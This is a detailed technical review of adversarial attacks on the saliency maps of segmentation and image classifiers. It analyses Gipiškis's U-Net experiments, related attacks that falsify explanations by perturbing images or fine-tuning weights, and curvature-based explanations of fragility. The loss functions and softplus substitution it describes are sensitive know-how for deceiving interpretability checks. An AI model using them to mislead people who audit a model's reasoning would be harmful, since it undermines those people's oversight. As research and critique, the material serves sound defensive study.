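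Most of the heatmaps that Gipiškis inspected have a thin light band around the original mask, where the similarity changes little. The typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 mainly describes shifts beyond this band, because large shifts far outnumber small ones. For example, a cutting line 80 pixels tall and 6 wide in the centre of a 192×192 image could move 93 pixels to either side and 56 pixels up or down, which gives 298 target masks. Only 20 of them are within five pixels of the original.

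The shape of the mask can also produce differences between directions. For the strip example, the table shows how many labels the attack has to change and how much of the original mask the shifted mask leaves uncovered.

| Shift of the strip | Labels to change | Share of the original mask left behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel sideways | 160 | 17% |
| 6 pixels sideways | 960 | 100% |
| 20 pixels sideways | 960 | 100% |
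| 6 pixels up | 72 | 7.5% |
| 20 pixels up | 240 | 25% |

A sideways shift of six pixels requires over 13 times as many label changes as an upward shift of the same distance. If SSIM falls faster for sideways shifts, the reason may be that the attack had to change more labels and needed a larger perturbation, rather than that the explanation is more fragile in that direction. Plotting SSIM against the number of changed labels, as well as against distance, would help distinguish these causes.

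### Should the map have stayed the same?

Gipiškis concludes from his experiments as a whole that gradient-based explanations have limited robustness and stability. The low scores after DAG support this only if a good explanation would have stayed the same when the mask changed. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) argue that an explanation should vary between two inputs on which the model behaves differently, because it is meant to represent the model's behaviour. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022), also about classifiers, likewise argues that one should demand robust scores only where the model itself is robust. An undefended U-Net whose mask changes under a DAG attack does not meet that condition.

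Agarwal and colleagues point out that even an unchanged label does not guarantee unchanged behaviour. They trained a small network to separate two classes of points and added slight noise to some of the points. All the noisy points kept their predicted class, but inside the network some of them looked more like points of the other class. They therefore measure the change in an explanation relative to the change in the model. In one version, $e_x$ is the explanation of input $x$, $h(x)$ is the vector of logits, and the instability of the explanation is

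$$\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{e_x-e_{x'}}{e_x}\right\|}{\max\big(\|h(x)-h(x')\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)},$$

where $x'$ ranges over slightly perturbed inputs with the same predicted class, the division in the numerator is separate for each score, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero.

Suppose an attack changes the saliency map by 5 and the logits by 10, while random noise changes the map by 1 and the logits by 0.1. The ratio of map change to logit change is 0.5 for the attack and 10 for the noise. The attack changes the map more, but relative to the change in the logits, the map is far less stable under noise.

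Agarwal and colleagues tested this measure on tables of personal data, such as credit records, and it would need some changes for segmentation. Many pixels in a saliency map have scores close to zero, and dividing by those scores would let these pixels dominate the result. The measure also requires the predicted class to stay the same, which would exclude every successful DAG attack. The change in the map can still be compared with the change in the logits, whereas Gipiškis's scores cover only the map.

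A faithful map need not change whenever the output does. In the ten-pixel network, brightening the image raises the logits but leaves the gradient unchanged, and the gradient is still correct. *Grad-CAM* (2016) contains a similar case from classification. An adversarial perturbation made VGG-16 more than 99.99% certain that a photograph of a dog and a cat showed an airliner. The probabilities of the correct breeds fell from 0.40 and 0.10 to almost zero, yet the heatmaps computed for those breeds still lay over the right animals.

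*Grad-CAM* presents this as robustness to adversarial noise. One photograph is weak evidence for that, but the result is consistent with how gradients work. Gradients show where a change would raise or lower a logit, and that location can stay the same even when the logit has dropped sharply. Whether a map should change after an attack therefore depends on whether the network now relies on different pixels, which SSIM between two maps cannot determine.

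Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) use a deletion test in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, the source of the segmentation stability figures in the previous section. They average the probability of a class over the explained region, replace the top-scoring fifth of the region's pixels with a mean value, and measure how far the average falls. A drop from 0.90 to 0.45, for example, gives a score of 0.5. Running the test on the clean and the attacked image, each with its own map, would show whether the attacked image's map is still a good account of the network.

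The benchmark also deletes high-scoring pixels outside the region and counts a large effect there as a fault. After an attack, however, the output may depend on those pixels. Bortsova and colleagues found that the perturbation that reshaped a heart in a chest X-ray did not lie over the heart, so a map that highlights distant pixels could be right. Deleting pixels from an attacked image also removes part of the perturbation, which may restore the original mask. The output does depend on the perturbation, but an experimenter who wants to know about the object in the photograph would have to account for this restoration.

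### The region can move the map

The saliency map can also change because the explained region $A$, the set of output pixels whose logits are summed, changes. Gipiškis defines $A$ only as a set of pixels of interest and does not say whether he kept it fixed in the DAG experiment. His account suggests that he took it from each new mask, because he writes that when an attack fails, the saliency map is calculated for an output that has changed too little, which would make little sense if he were still using the original region. In his second experiment, he explicitly defines $A$ as the area that the network assigns to the class.

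If $A$ did follow the mask, sliding the mask would be enough to change the map, as it was in the ten-pixel network. When the strip moves one pixel sideways, a sixth of the single-pixel maps in the sum are replaced, mostly by maps for neighbouring pixels that depend on much the same part of the image. After six pixels, none of the original maps remain. This alone should produce high similarity close to the mask and lower similarity further away, even if the attack had no effect on the network's gradients, so the thin band in the heatmaps is weak evidence about adversarial perturbations.

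In *Saliency Cards*, Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022) review 25 papers on saliency methods and 33 evaluations of them, and distinguish how a map responds to its input, to the model and to the label it explains. In segmentation, the region being explained is part of the label. The DAG experiment changes the input, and if the region is predicted again, it also changes what the map explains.

Four further maps for each peach would separate the possible causes. Comparing each of them with the original map isolates a different effect.

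| Image | Explained region | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Target mask | The move of the region alone |
| Attacked | Original mask | The change in the gradients alone |
| Attacked | Newly predicted mask | Both effects together |
| Clean with random noise | Original mask | Ordinary instability |

The map in the top row requires one gradient computation per target mask and no attack. If its SSIM were also between 0.1 and 0.3, most of the published effect could have come from the region moving. If its SSIM stayed near 1 while the attacked image's map over the original region scored 0.2, the perturbation must have changed the gradients.

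Studies of classifiers can have the same difficulty. In *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*, Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022) used a score based on SSIM to compare Grad-CAM heatmaps before and after single-step FGSM attacks on five classifiers. The highlighted region shifted consistently in all five. To attribute such a shift to the perturbation, one has to compute both heatmaps for the same class. Otherwise they may differ because one was computed for "dog" and the other for "airliner".

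### Random noise and failed attacks

The experiment does not compare the perturbation with random noise of the same size. Repetto and colleagues point out that in medical image classifiers, a small perturbation can change an explanation substantially even when the prediction stays the same. The moved mask may therefore not be the cause of the low scores. If random noise also lowered the peach maps' scores to 0.2, the low scores would reflect the maps' ordinary instability.

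Gipiškis also observed that the thresholded maps tended to become more visible during the attack than the map of the clean image, which suggests that more gradient values exceeded the threshold. This change could help detect the attack, but it would be of little use if noise or a change in lighting had the same effect. Comparing the maps with those of noisy images could help clarify this.

Failed attacks distort the scores in the other direction. In one drone photograph, the target mask had moved to the edge of the image, but the result had barely changed after 50 iterations. The heatmap was almost uniform, which Gipiškis takes as a sign that the attack had failed, either because it ran for too few iterations or because of something about the image. A reader who saw only the high similarity might have concluded that the explanation was robust.

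Partial failures are harder to spot. If the target is ten pixels away and the attack moves the mask by only two, the heatmap still records the score at ten pixels. Such failures would raise the average SSIM at large distances and make the saliency maps look more stable than they were under successful attacks. Gipiškis acknowledges that further work must determine how much the scores depend on the data and the model rather than on failed attacks. A simple start would be to report the IoU between each final mask and its target. Experimenters could then exclude attacks below a chosen IoU or plot SSIM against the distance the mask actually moved.

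In a later benchmark, Sakib and colleagues take the explained region from the reference mask, using the most common foreground class in each image, so a change in the prediction cannot move the region. They also test random noise. Of the four explanation methods they compared, Seg-XRes-CAM was the most stable, and a method that masks parts of the image was the least stable. They ran no adversarial attack, so the benchmark cannot show how much an optimised perturbation adds to the effect of noise. No published segmentation study appears to combine a fixed region, matched noise and a check on the success of each attack.

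### What an operator would see

Some of these objections matter less if the aim is to describe what an operator sees. A system in use would normally explain the mask it has just predicted, so the region being explained should change with the mask. The low SSIM scores then show that the operator would see a very different saliency map from the one the clean image would have produced, whatever the cause.

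However, the operator does not have the clean saliency map for comparison. If the saliency map has moved with the mask, both point to the same false cutting line, and the map may make the error more convincing. This can happen even if the map is perfectly faithful, because it would then correctly show what the wrong mask depends on.

Moving an object in the segmentation is also a realistic aim for an attacker. Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021) note in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models* that many attacks damage the segmentation so badly that they are easy to spot. They designed attacks that change chosen labels and preserve the others, and one of their three basic types moves an object. They reported relatively high success rates on three datasets of driving scenes. On a peach, a shift of a few pixels could put the cut in the wrong place while the mask still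 looked normal.

The U-Net's own errors would make such a shift harder to notice. Moving the six-pixel strip sideways by one pixel gives a Dice score of 0.83 against its original position, and moving it by two pixels gives 0.67. The network's average score against the hand-drawn masks is 0.778, between the two, so an operator used to errors of that size has little reason to suspect an attack. The thin band also suggests that the saliency map changes least for shifts this small, so the map might not reveal the attack either.

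Even comparing the saliency map with the clean one would not reliably reveal an attack. Repetto and colleagues cite earlier work on medical classifiers in which an attack changed the predicted class while keeping the explanation visually consistent with the original. An attacker who knew that an operator was checking the map for changes could try the same on a segmentation network.

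## Changing the saliency map while the segmentation stays the same

An attacker can also change the saliency map while keeping the segmentation mask the same. Researchers demonstrated this kind of attack on image classifiers several years before anyone tried it on a segmentation network, and the segmentation attack reuses most of their method.

### Attacks on a classifier's map

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) attacks classifiers' saliency maps with signed gradient steps like those described earlier, except that they increase the change in the map instead of the loss. It measures that change in three ways. The top-$k$ attack lowers the scores of the pixels that were most important at the start, the mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as it can, and the targeted attack concentrates saliency in a region chosen by the attacker.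 Each map is divided by its sum, so scaling all the scores up or down doesn't count as a change. After 300 steps, the algorithm returns the intermediate image whose map changed most, among those that kept their label.

They tested the attacks on 512 ImageNet photographs with SqueezeNet, a small classifier. In one photograph, a perturbation bounded at 8 units moved the saliency from a trailer truck to the cloud above it, while the label remained "trailer truck". Integrated gradients were harder to attack than vanilla gradients, but the attacks worked on both. Even random noise of 8 units left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels in place. The noise mostly rearranged local detail and kept the overall shape of the map, whereas the mass-centre attack changed what a viewer would notice.

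Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a complete picture of the attacker's choice. In their best-known example, the heatmap spells out a sentence saying that the explanation was manipulated. With $h(x)$ as the map of image $x$, $h^t$ as the target map and $g(x)$ as the network's output, they minimise

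$$\|h(x_{adv})-h^t\|^2+\lambda\,\|g(x_{adv})-g(x)\|^2.$$

The first term moves the saliency map towards the target. The second keeps the whole output close to its original value, which is stricter than keeping only the label the same. The perturbation has no fixed bound, so its size has to be checked afterwards.

For each of six explanation methods, Dombrowski and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and perturbed one photograph in each pair so that its map would match the other's. The label predicted by the classifier, VGG-16, did not change for any image, and the median change in its output was on the order of 0.001. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, and the perturbed photographs looked almost the same as the originals. Three other classifiers gave comparable results.

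Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the changed map to a fragile network, not to an error in the map. A gradient map describes how the network responds to tiny changes around one image, and after the attack it still does so correctly for the perturbed image. This distinction matters to anyone trying to repair the problem, but it is little help to an operator, who sees two photographs that look identical and would accept either map as the explanation.

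### Why the attacker replaces ReLU

A network with two pixels and one logit shows both how such an attack is possible and why it is awkward to compute. Let

$$a(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),$$

which is simply the larger of the two values. For the image (0.50, 0.49), the logit is 0.50 and the vanilla gradient map is (1, 0). Changing each pixel by 0.01 gives (0.49, 0.50). The logit is still 0.50, but the map is now (0, 1).

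Gradient descent would not find this perturbation. The map stays at exactly (1, 0) until $x_1$ drops below $x_2$ and then jumps, so its derivative is zero on both sides of the jump and gives the attacker no direction to follow. The same problem arises in deep networks built from ReLU units, whose second derivative is zero wherever it exists. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replace ReLU during the optimization with softplus, a smooth version of it:

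$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\log\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right).$$

Softplus approaches ReLU as $\beta$ increases. They usually raise $\beta$ from 10 to 100 over the run, which they found slightly better than keeping it constant. A likely reason is that a small $\beta$ gives the attacker a usable signal from many more units, while a large $\beta$ brings the softplus network closer to the network under attack. For example, a unit whose input lies 0.1 from the bend has a second derivative of about 2 at $\beta=10$ but only 0.0045 at $\beta=100$.

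The same perturbation can change the softplus and ReLU maps by different amounts, so an image that fools the softplus network may not fool the original ReLU network. In the two-pixel example with $\beta=10$, swapping the pixel values reverses the ReLU map completely but only changes the softplus map from (0.52, 0.48) to (0.48, 0.52). The softplus map can also change more than the ReLU map. For the classifier DenseNet-121, Dombrowski and colleagues had to use values of $\beta$ from 30 to 300, because at lower values the softplus map did not resemble the ReLU map. They tested the finished images on the original network. Ghorbani and colleagues, who used the same substitution, also found that their perturbations worked on the original network.

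### Changing the network instead of the image

Someone who controls the network can falsify its maps without changing any image. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned classifiers with a loss term that favors false maps while preserving accuracy. Their passive fooling makes the maps uninformative, and their active fooling makes the maps of one class look like those of another. The effect carried over to the entire validation set and to explanation methods not targeted in fine-tuning.

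Unlike perturbing an image, altering the network requires access to training or to the stored weights, affects every image at once, and cannot be countered by cleaning the camera's input. A dishonest supplier could use it to hide what a network relies on, whereas an outsider would have to perturb images one by one.

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, trained networks to put their Grad-CAM heatmaps along the edges of the image. On a task of detecting fake irises, a network trained this way classified 97.7% of images correctly, compared with 97.2% for one trained on regions that people had marked as important. Piland and colleagues trace the weakness to the use of a single logit, whose gradient can change without any effect on the probabilities. They replace the logit $y_c$ in Grad-CAM with its lead over the average of the others,

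$$\Delta_c=y_c-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne c}y_j.$$

On untampered networks, the new method gives almost the same heatmaps as Grad-CAM. After one epoch of malicious fine-tuning on ImageNet, the heatmaps of the classifier ResNet-50 had changed by a mean squared error of 0.232 under Grad-CAM and 0.057 under the new method. On ConvNeXt, the new method did no better than Grad-CAM (0.115 against 0.111). Grad-CAM++, which uses a single logit, reached 0.063 on ResNet-50, so the logit differences cannot fully explain the new method's resistance to the tampering. The test did not include an attacker who trained against the new method directly.

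### The attack on segmentation maps

Gipiškis adapted Dombrowski and colleagues' attack to the two U-Nets from his experiments with DAG, one for peaches and one for drone photographs. Let $x$ be the image under attack, with class $c_1$ and explained region $A_1$. A second image $y$, which may be the same photograph, supplies the target map for class $c_2$ and region $A_2$. Writing $p(x)$ for the class probabilities at all pixels, the loss is

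$$\lambda_1\|G_{A_2}(y,c_2)-G_{A_1}(x_{adv},c_1)\|^2+\lambda_2\|p(x)-p(x_{adv})\|^2+\lambda_3\|x-x_{adv}\|^2.$$

The first term is the distance between the attacked map and its target. The second is the change in the segmentation output, summed over every pixel and class. The third, which Gipiškis added, is the change in the image. Without this term, the perturbation often visibly distorted the image, which he had not expected from the work on classifiers.

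In the DAG experiments, the saliency map could have changed just because the region being explained moved. That is much less plausible here, because the second term keeps the segmentation mask, and therefore the region, nearly unchanged. Random noise is also a less plausible explanation here, because it might scramble a map but is very unlikely to turn it into one particular other map.

However, the output term compares probabilities, while the saliency map is computed from logits. Adding the same shift to all the logits at a pixel can change the map without changing the probabilities, so part of the change in the map may reflect a quantity that does not affect the mask. Explaining a difference between logits, as Piland and colleagues do for classifiers, would remove the effect of this shift. It would not fully prevent the attack, because the gradient of a difference can also change while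 its value stays the same.

Gipiškis shows one success on each dataset. In a drone photograph, the attack turned the saliency map for vegetation into the map for people in the same photograph. To save computation, he reduced the drone images to 432×288 pixels, which somewhat reduced the quality of the masks. In the peach example, he gave the cutting line of one peach the saliency map of another. This example is more convincing because he chose target maps that did not resemble the originals. The two drone maps may have been similar from the start, since they come from one photograph and share its edges, and Gipiškis notes that the masks for people and vegetation do not look very different.

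He used softplus in place of ReLU during the optimization, for the same reason as Dombrowski and colleagues. He does not report testing the finished images on the original ReLU network. The phrase "during optimization" suggests that he restored ReLU afterwards, but it is unclear whether the published maps come from the original U-Net or the softplus version.

### What each term contributes

To measure the effect of each loss term, Gipiškis attacked 30 randomly selected images for 500 iterations each, with different terms switched on. The table lists the average squared errors at the end. "Map" is the distance to the target map, "output" is the change in the segmentation, and "image" is the change in the picture.

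| Terms in the loss | Peach map (10⁻⁹) | Peach output (10⁻⁴) | Peach image (10⁻⁶) | Drone map (10⁻¹⁰) | Drone output (10⁻⁵) | Drone image (10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map only | 3.73 | 69.1 | 6.28 | 3.15 | 358 | 570 |
| Map and output | 3.74 | 1.03 | 6.79 | 4.82 | 2.51 | 70.1 |
| Map and image | 3.69 | 62.9 | 2.03 | 4.05 | 5.05 | 19.0 |
| All three | 3.79 | 1.07 | 1.98 | 5.59 | 1.15 | 6.22 |

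On the peaches, adding the output term cut the change in the segmentation from 6.91×10⁻³ to 1.03×10⁻⁴, a factor of 67, and left the map equally far from its target. If the whole error came from pixels that switched from certain "peach" to certain "cutting line" or back, it would amount to about 255 of the 36,864 pixels in a 192×192 mask without the term and about four with it. However, the error does not measure how many labels changed, because a pixel whose probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49 changes its label but adds almost nothing to the average. The Dice score between the masks before and after the attack would be the natural check, but it is not reported.

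On the drone photographs, the loss terms conflict. The full loss left the map 77% further from its target than the map term alone did (5.59×10⁻¹⁰ against 3.15×10⁻¹⁰), but it made the output error about 300 times smaller and the image error about 90 times smaller. Even without the output term, the image term reduces the output error 71-fold, because a smaller perturbation changes both the map and the output less.

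Gipiškis concludes that three terms work better than two. The table supports this for the peaches, where the image error fell to less than a third of its earlier value with hardly any loss elsewhere. For the drone images, the third term reduced the image error 11-fold but made the match with the target 16% worse. An attacker who needs to stay hidden would accept that trade-off. The balance depends on weights that Gipiškis set by hand for each dataset.

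### How close did the maps get?

These results don't include the distance between the map and its target before the attack, so a final distance of 3.79×10⁻⁹ is hard to interpret. *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations (2020)* reports values from before and after the attack. In its classification test, the attack tries to remove the saliency from a central square of the map. The square's share of the integrated gradients fell from 0.38 to 0.015, about 4% of its original value.

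In the peach results, all four versions of the loss ended within 3% of the same map distance. This could mean that keeping the mask and the image intact did not hinder the attacker, or that the map barely moved in any of them. We cannot tell which from the weights, because they give only a lower bound on the starting distance. At the start of a run the image is unchanged, so the output and image terms are zero and the loss is just the map term. With Gipiškis's weights and the averages in the table, the full peach loss ends at about 400, including 379 from the map term. If the optimization lowered the loss at all, the maps began at a distance of at least 4.0×10⁻⁹, which is only about 5% more than where they ended.

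It is also unclear how Gipiškis scaled his maps. Dombrowski and colleagues make every map sum to 1, and Gipiškis may have done the same, since he gives the map term the same weight of 10¹¹ as they do. The average score in a peach map would then be 1/36,864, and the final squared error would be about five times the square of that average. Whether this is a good match depends on how the saliency is distributed. If 2% of the pixels share all the saliency equally, two maps with no salient pixels in common have a squared error of 100 times the squared average, so five would be close agreement. If the scores are spread out and follow an exponential distribution, two unrelated maps have an error of only twice the squared average, so five would be a failure. The published peach example looks like a success, but it is one image. Gipiškis does not define success or give a success rate, though he does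 report that more iterations usually brought the map closer to its target and that 100 were sometimes enough.

If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, the perturbation from the full loss changed a typical colour value by 0.36 of an 8-bit unit on the peach images and by 0.64 on the drone images. Saving the peach images as ordinary 8-bit files would therefore round away most of the perturbation.

An average can also hide local damage. Gipiškis shows an attacked image with visible distortions near the corners and accepts that they invalidate the attack. If the average drone perturbation were concentrated in a 20×20-pixel corner, each colour value there would change by about 11 units.

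The setting also favours the attacker, because the images are small and the attack has white-box access, which it needs to differentiate through the network twice. Both networks are U-Nets, so other architectures remain untested. Gipiškis has shown that the saliency map of a segmentation network can be steered towards a chosen target in some cases. However, two examples and an average reported without its starting value are not enough to support his broader claim that such explanations can be attacked "to generate arbitrary explanations".

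### Is a whole mask harder to hold still than a label?

Gipiškis reports that segmentation maps take longer to attack than classification maps, and he expects the attack to be easier on smaller images with fewer classes. One possible reason is that keeping a mask unchanged imposes far more conditions than keeping a label unchanged, but no published experiment has tested this directly.

*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations (2022)* notes that having to keep a classifier's prediction unchanged can make the manipulation more difficult. A classifier has only one label to preserve, so Ghorbani and colleagues could discard the steps at which it changed. In segmentation, with tens of thousands of labels, nearly every step might change at least one, which might leave no image to return.

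Holding the output fixed restricts an attacker more in segmentation than in classification, because a segmentation model outputs many more probabilities. An ImageNet classifier such as VGG-16 takes 150,528 colour values and outputs 1,000 probabilities, of which 999 are independent because they sum to 1. To a first approximation, holding them all fixed removes 999 of the 150,528 directions in which the attacker can move the image. A two-class peach mask has 36,864 independent probabilities and its image has 110,592 colour values, so holding the mask fixed removes up to a third of the directions. A drone photograph of 432×288 pixels has 373,248 colour values. With 20 classes, its mask has about 2.4 million independent probabilities, more than six times as many, so there may be no direction that leaves them all exactly unchanged.

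The ablation fits this pattern. Keeping the segmentation the same left the map no further from its target on the two-class peach images, but further from it on the 20-class drone images. However, the two experiments also differ in image content, learning rate and weights, and the peach maps may not have moved much at all. Chen and colleagues, who attack labels rather than maps, provide indirect support. They name damage to the labels that should stay the same as one of the main challenges in designing a stealthy attack on a segmentation network.

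There are also good reasons to doubt the conjecture. Neighbouring pixels usually keep or change their labels together, so the number of conditions that restrict the attacker is much smaller than the full count. The attacker also doesn't need to keep each pixel's probabilities exactly the same. Most pixels inside a road or a peach have a wide margin between their two highest logits, so their probabilities can drift a little without changing the mask.

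Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction that changes a classifier's saliency map fastest with the one that changes its prediction fastest, for 1,000 small images, and described the two as orthogonal. This would suggest that an attacker can change one without changing the other, although almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles in a space of several thousand dimensions. Researchers could test this directly on a segmentation network by comparing the direction that changes the map fastest with those that change the mask fastest, or by attacking one network repeatedly while holding a growing share of the mask fixed.

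### Newer attacks on other kinds of model

Gipiškis's attack appears to be the only published one that targets a segmentation network's saliency map and tries to preserve the mask. Work on other models has continued, and some of it relaxes the need for white-box access.

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, attack classifiers using only their predictions and explanations. For a given photograph, they find the class with the second-highest predicted probability, take the image that the network assigns to that class with the most confidence, and faintly blend that image's most salient pixels into the photograph at the same positions. The attack takes a single step, and the attacker computes no gradients. However, the attacker needs access to the system's saliency maps and cannot choose what the new map will look like.

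Their comparison with Gaussian noise makes the result less alarming for ResNet-18, one of the two networks they tested. They measure the total absolute change in the map as a percentage of the original map. When they blended in the top 20% of the salient pixels at a strength of 3%, the attack changed ResNet-18's vanilla gradient maps by 56%, and noise changed them by 46%. For ViT-B16, a transformer, the figures were 58% and 30%. Most of the effect on ResNet-18 therefore comes from its maps being unstable under any disturbance. With only the top 1% of pixels and another explanation method, DeepLIFT SHAP, noise changed ResNet-18's maps more than the attack did.

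Babadi and Karimipour (May 2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, extended explanation attacks to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their attack, X-Shift, shifts CLIP's heatmaps towards an unrelated concept, such as "ground" in a picture labelled "bench". They call it a grey-box attack, but it uses the model's gradients and so needs most of the access that a white-box attack does. On ImageNet photographs, the most salient patches before and after the attack overlapped with an IoU of 0.45 to 0.55, depending on the version of CLIP, and the predicted probabilities changed by at most 0.004. The attack did much less on Flickr30k, another set of photographs, where the overlap remained between 0.73 and 0.87.

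Babadi and Karimipour's ablation contradicts their account of why their attack works. They write that the heatmap hardly moves without the term that targets the explanation. But in their table, the version without that term has the lowest overlap of the three they tried, 0.72 compared with 0.79 for the full attack, so its heatmap changed the most. The full attack brings the image slightly closer to the target text, so the term may affect the direction of the change rather than cause it.

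The heatmaps in this study also differ from gradient maps because they score how well each patch of the image matches a word. This makes them more like a coarse segmentation than a record of what the output depends on. X-Shift changes the scores of the image's parts while keeping the label for the whole image, whereas an explanation attack on a segmentation network must also keep the labels of the parts.

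## Why gradient maps change so easily, and what makes them steadier

Sarpong and Commey argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, that many failures of saliency maps, including manipulation by attackers, come from mathematical choices inside each method. For a vanilla gradient map, the key choice is to use the slope of the explained number at one exact image. The slope can be very different for a slightly different image, and curvature measures how fast it changes.

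### Curvature times distance

Let $S(x)$ be the explained number and $G(x)$ its gradient map. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, $H_{ij}=\partial^2 S/\partial x_i\partial x_j$. Each entry is the rate at which the score of input value $i$ changes as value $j$ changes. Adding up these changes along the straight line from the image to its perturbed copy gives

$$G(x+\delta)-G(x)=\int_0^1 H(x+t\delta)\,\delta\,dt, \qquad \|G(x+\delta)-G(x)\|_2\le \max_{0\le t\le 1}\|H(x+t\delta)\|_2\;\|\delta\|_2 .$$

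Here $\|H\|_2$ is the largest factor by which $H$ can stretch a vector, which is the strongest curvature in any direction. If it never exceeds 5 along the line and the perturbation has an L2 length of 0.01, the map can change by at most 0.05.

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, derive this bound for any path between the two images, whether or not the output changes along the way. They measure curvature by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $H$, which is never smaller than $\|H\|_2$.

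An earlier bound, from the 2019 paper in which Dombrowski and colleagues made a heatmap spell out a sentence, applies only when the output stays constant. All images with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it, so the map can turn only as fast as the surface bends. With $n(x)$ as the gradient rescaled to length 1,

$$\|n(x)-n(x')\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d_g(x,x')\le\beta C\,d_g(x,x').$$

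$\lambda_{\max}$ is the maximum curvature of the surface, $d_g$ is the distance between the images along the surface, and $\beta$ is the sharpness of the softplus function that replaces ReLU. The constant $C$ depends on the weights and grows as the gradient gets smaller, so a slight perturbation can change the map completely where the output is nearly flat. The distance along a highly curved surface can also be much greater than the straight-line distance, so two images that look identical may be far apart along the surface.

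Both results are upper limits. Low curvature guarantees a steady map, but high curvature only leaves room for an attack.

### Kinks

The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero. A ReLU network therefore consists of linear pieces, with a constant gradient inside each piece and a jump at every edge. Its Hessian is zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the edges, so the bound has no finite value. Softplus replaces the jump with a gradual climb:

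$$\text{softplus}_\beta''(z)=\frac{\beta e^{\beta z}}{(1+e^{\beta z})^2}\le\frac{\beta}{4}.$$

The peak is at $z=0$ and equals 2.5 for $\beta=10$ and 25 for $\beta=100$. The slope still rises from 0 to 1, but a smaller $\beta$ spreads the rise over a wider range of inputs, so a small perturbation changes the slope less.

The two-pixel network from the previous section, whose logit is the larger of its two pixel values, shows the effect. With softplus in place of ReLU, its strongest curvature is $\beta/2$, in the direction that brightens one pixel and darkens the other, and it has no curvature in the direction that brightens both equally. The table shows the result of changing the image from (0.50, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.50), a perturbation of length 0.014 that leaves the logit unchanged.

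| $\beta$ | Map before the swap | Strongest curvature | Upper limit on the change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.502, 0.498) | 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 10 | (0.525, 0.475) | 5 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 100 | (0.731, 0.269) | 50 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | (1.000, 0.000) | 500 | 7.1 | 1.41 |
| ReLU | (1, 0) | none defined | none | 1.41 |

The limit is accurate for small $\beta$ but far too high for large $\beta$, because the map cannot change any further once it has reversed.

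The weights matter too. For a fully connected softplus network with $L$ layers whose weight matrices all have Frobenius norm $w$, the bound that Dombrowski and colleagues prove in 2020 simplifies to

$$\|H\|_F\le\frac{\beta}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{L}w^{L+m}.$$

With three layers and $w=2$, the sum is 112. Reducing each norm by 10% lowers the sum by 43%, to about 63. This is their argument for weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. Some of the benefit is only a change of scale, since smaller weights also shrink the gradient itself. The bound is also very loose for image networks, because a convolution written as a full matrix repeats its filter at every position. On a 192×192 grid, the matrix's Frobenius norm is about 192 times the filter's.

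### A region adds up the curvature of its logits

A segmentation map explains a sum of logits over the region $A$, and second derivatives add in the same way as first derivatives:

$$H_A=\sum_{p\in A}H_p, \qquad \|H_A\|_2\le\sum_{p\in A}\|H_p\|_2 .$$

Suppose $A$ contains 100 pixels and each logit has a curvature of 1 in a single direction. If all 100 share that direction, the sum has a curvature of 100. If the directions are perpendicular, the strongest curvature remains 1, although the map is the sum of 100 maps and usually much larger than a single pixel's map. If the logits share a direction but half curve upwards and half downwards, their curvatures cancel.

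In a network with one hidden layer, the shared directions are the input weight vectors of the hidden units. Let $a_p(x)=\sum_k v_{pk}\,\text{softplus}_\beta(w_k\cdot x)$, where $w_k$ holds the input weights of hidden unit $k$ and $v_{pk}$ is its weight in the logit at pixel $p$. Unit $k$ adds curvature along $w_k$ to every logit it feeds, and its contribution to the curvature of the summed logits is proportional to $\sum_{p\in A}v_{pk}$. A unit that supports the class across the whole region therefore adds a lot of curvature, while one that raises the logit at some pixels and lowers it at others adds little. So choosing a larger region does not by itself make a map steadier or more fragile.

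An experimenter can measure the strongest curvature for a particular region by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian, which turns almost any starting vector towards the direction of strongest curvature. Each multiplication takes only two backward passes and doesn't require writing out the Hessian, which would have 12 billion entries for a 192×192 colour image. The method requires a smooth activation function, such as softplus, in place of ReLU.

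### Why noise tests mislead

A 192×192 colour image has 110,592 input values. Suppose all the curvature is in one direction, with strength $\lambda$. A perturbation of length $r$ in that direction moves the map by $\lambda r$. A random perturbation of the same length is spread across all 110,592 directions, so its component in the curved direction is typically only $r/\sqrt{110{,}592}$, and it moves the map about 333 times less.

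Repeating the test with fresh noise hardly helps. The largest effect among 50 random perturbations is about 2.5 times the typical one, so an estimate of maximum sensitivity based on it can still be too low by a factor of roughly 130.

The factor of 333 is an extreme case. If $k$ directions share the curvature equally, the factor is $\sqrt{110{,}592/k}$, which is 33 for 100 directions and 3.3 for 10,000. Real classifiers seem to be some way from this extreme, since random noise alone displaced most of the top pixels in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments. The calculation also assumes that the curvature stays about the same across the perturbation, which is doubtful for a ReLU network.

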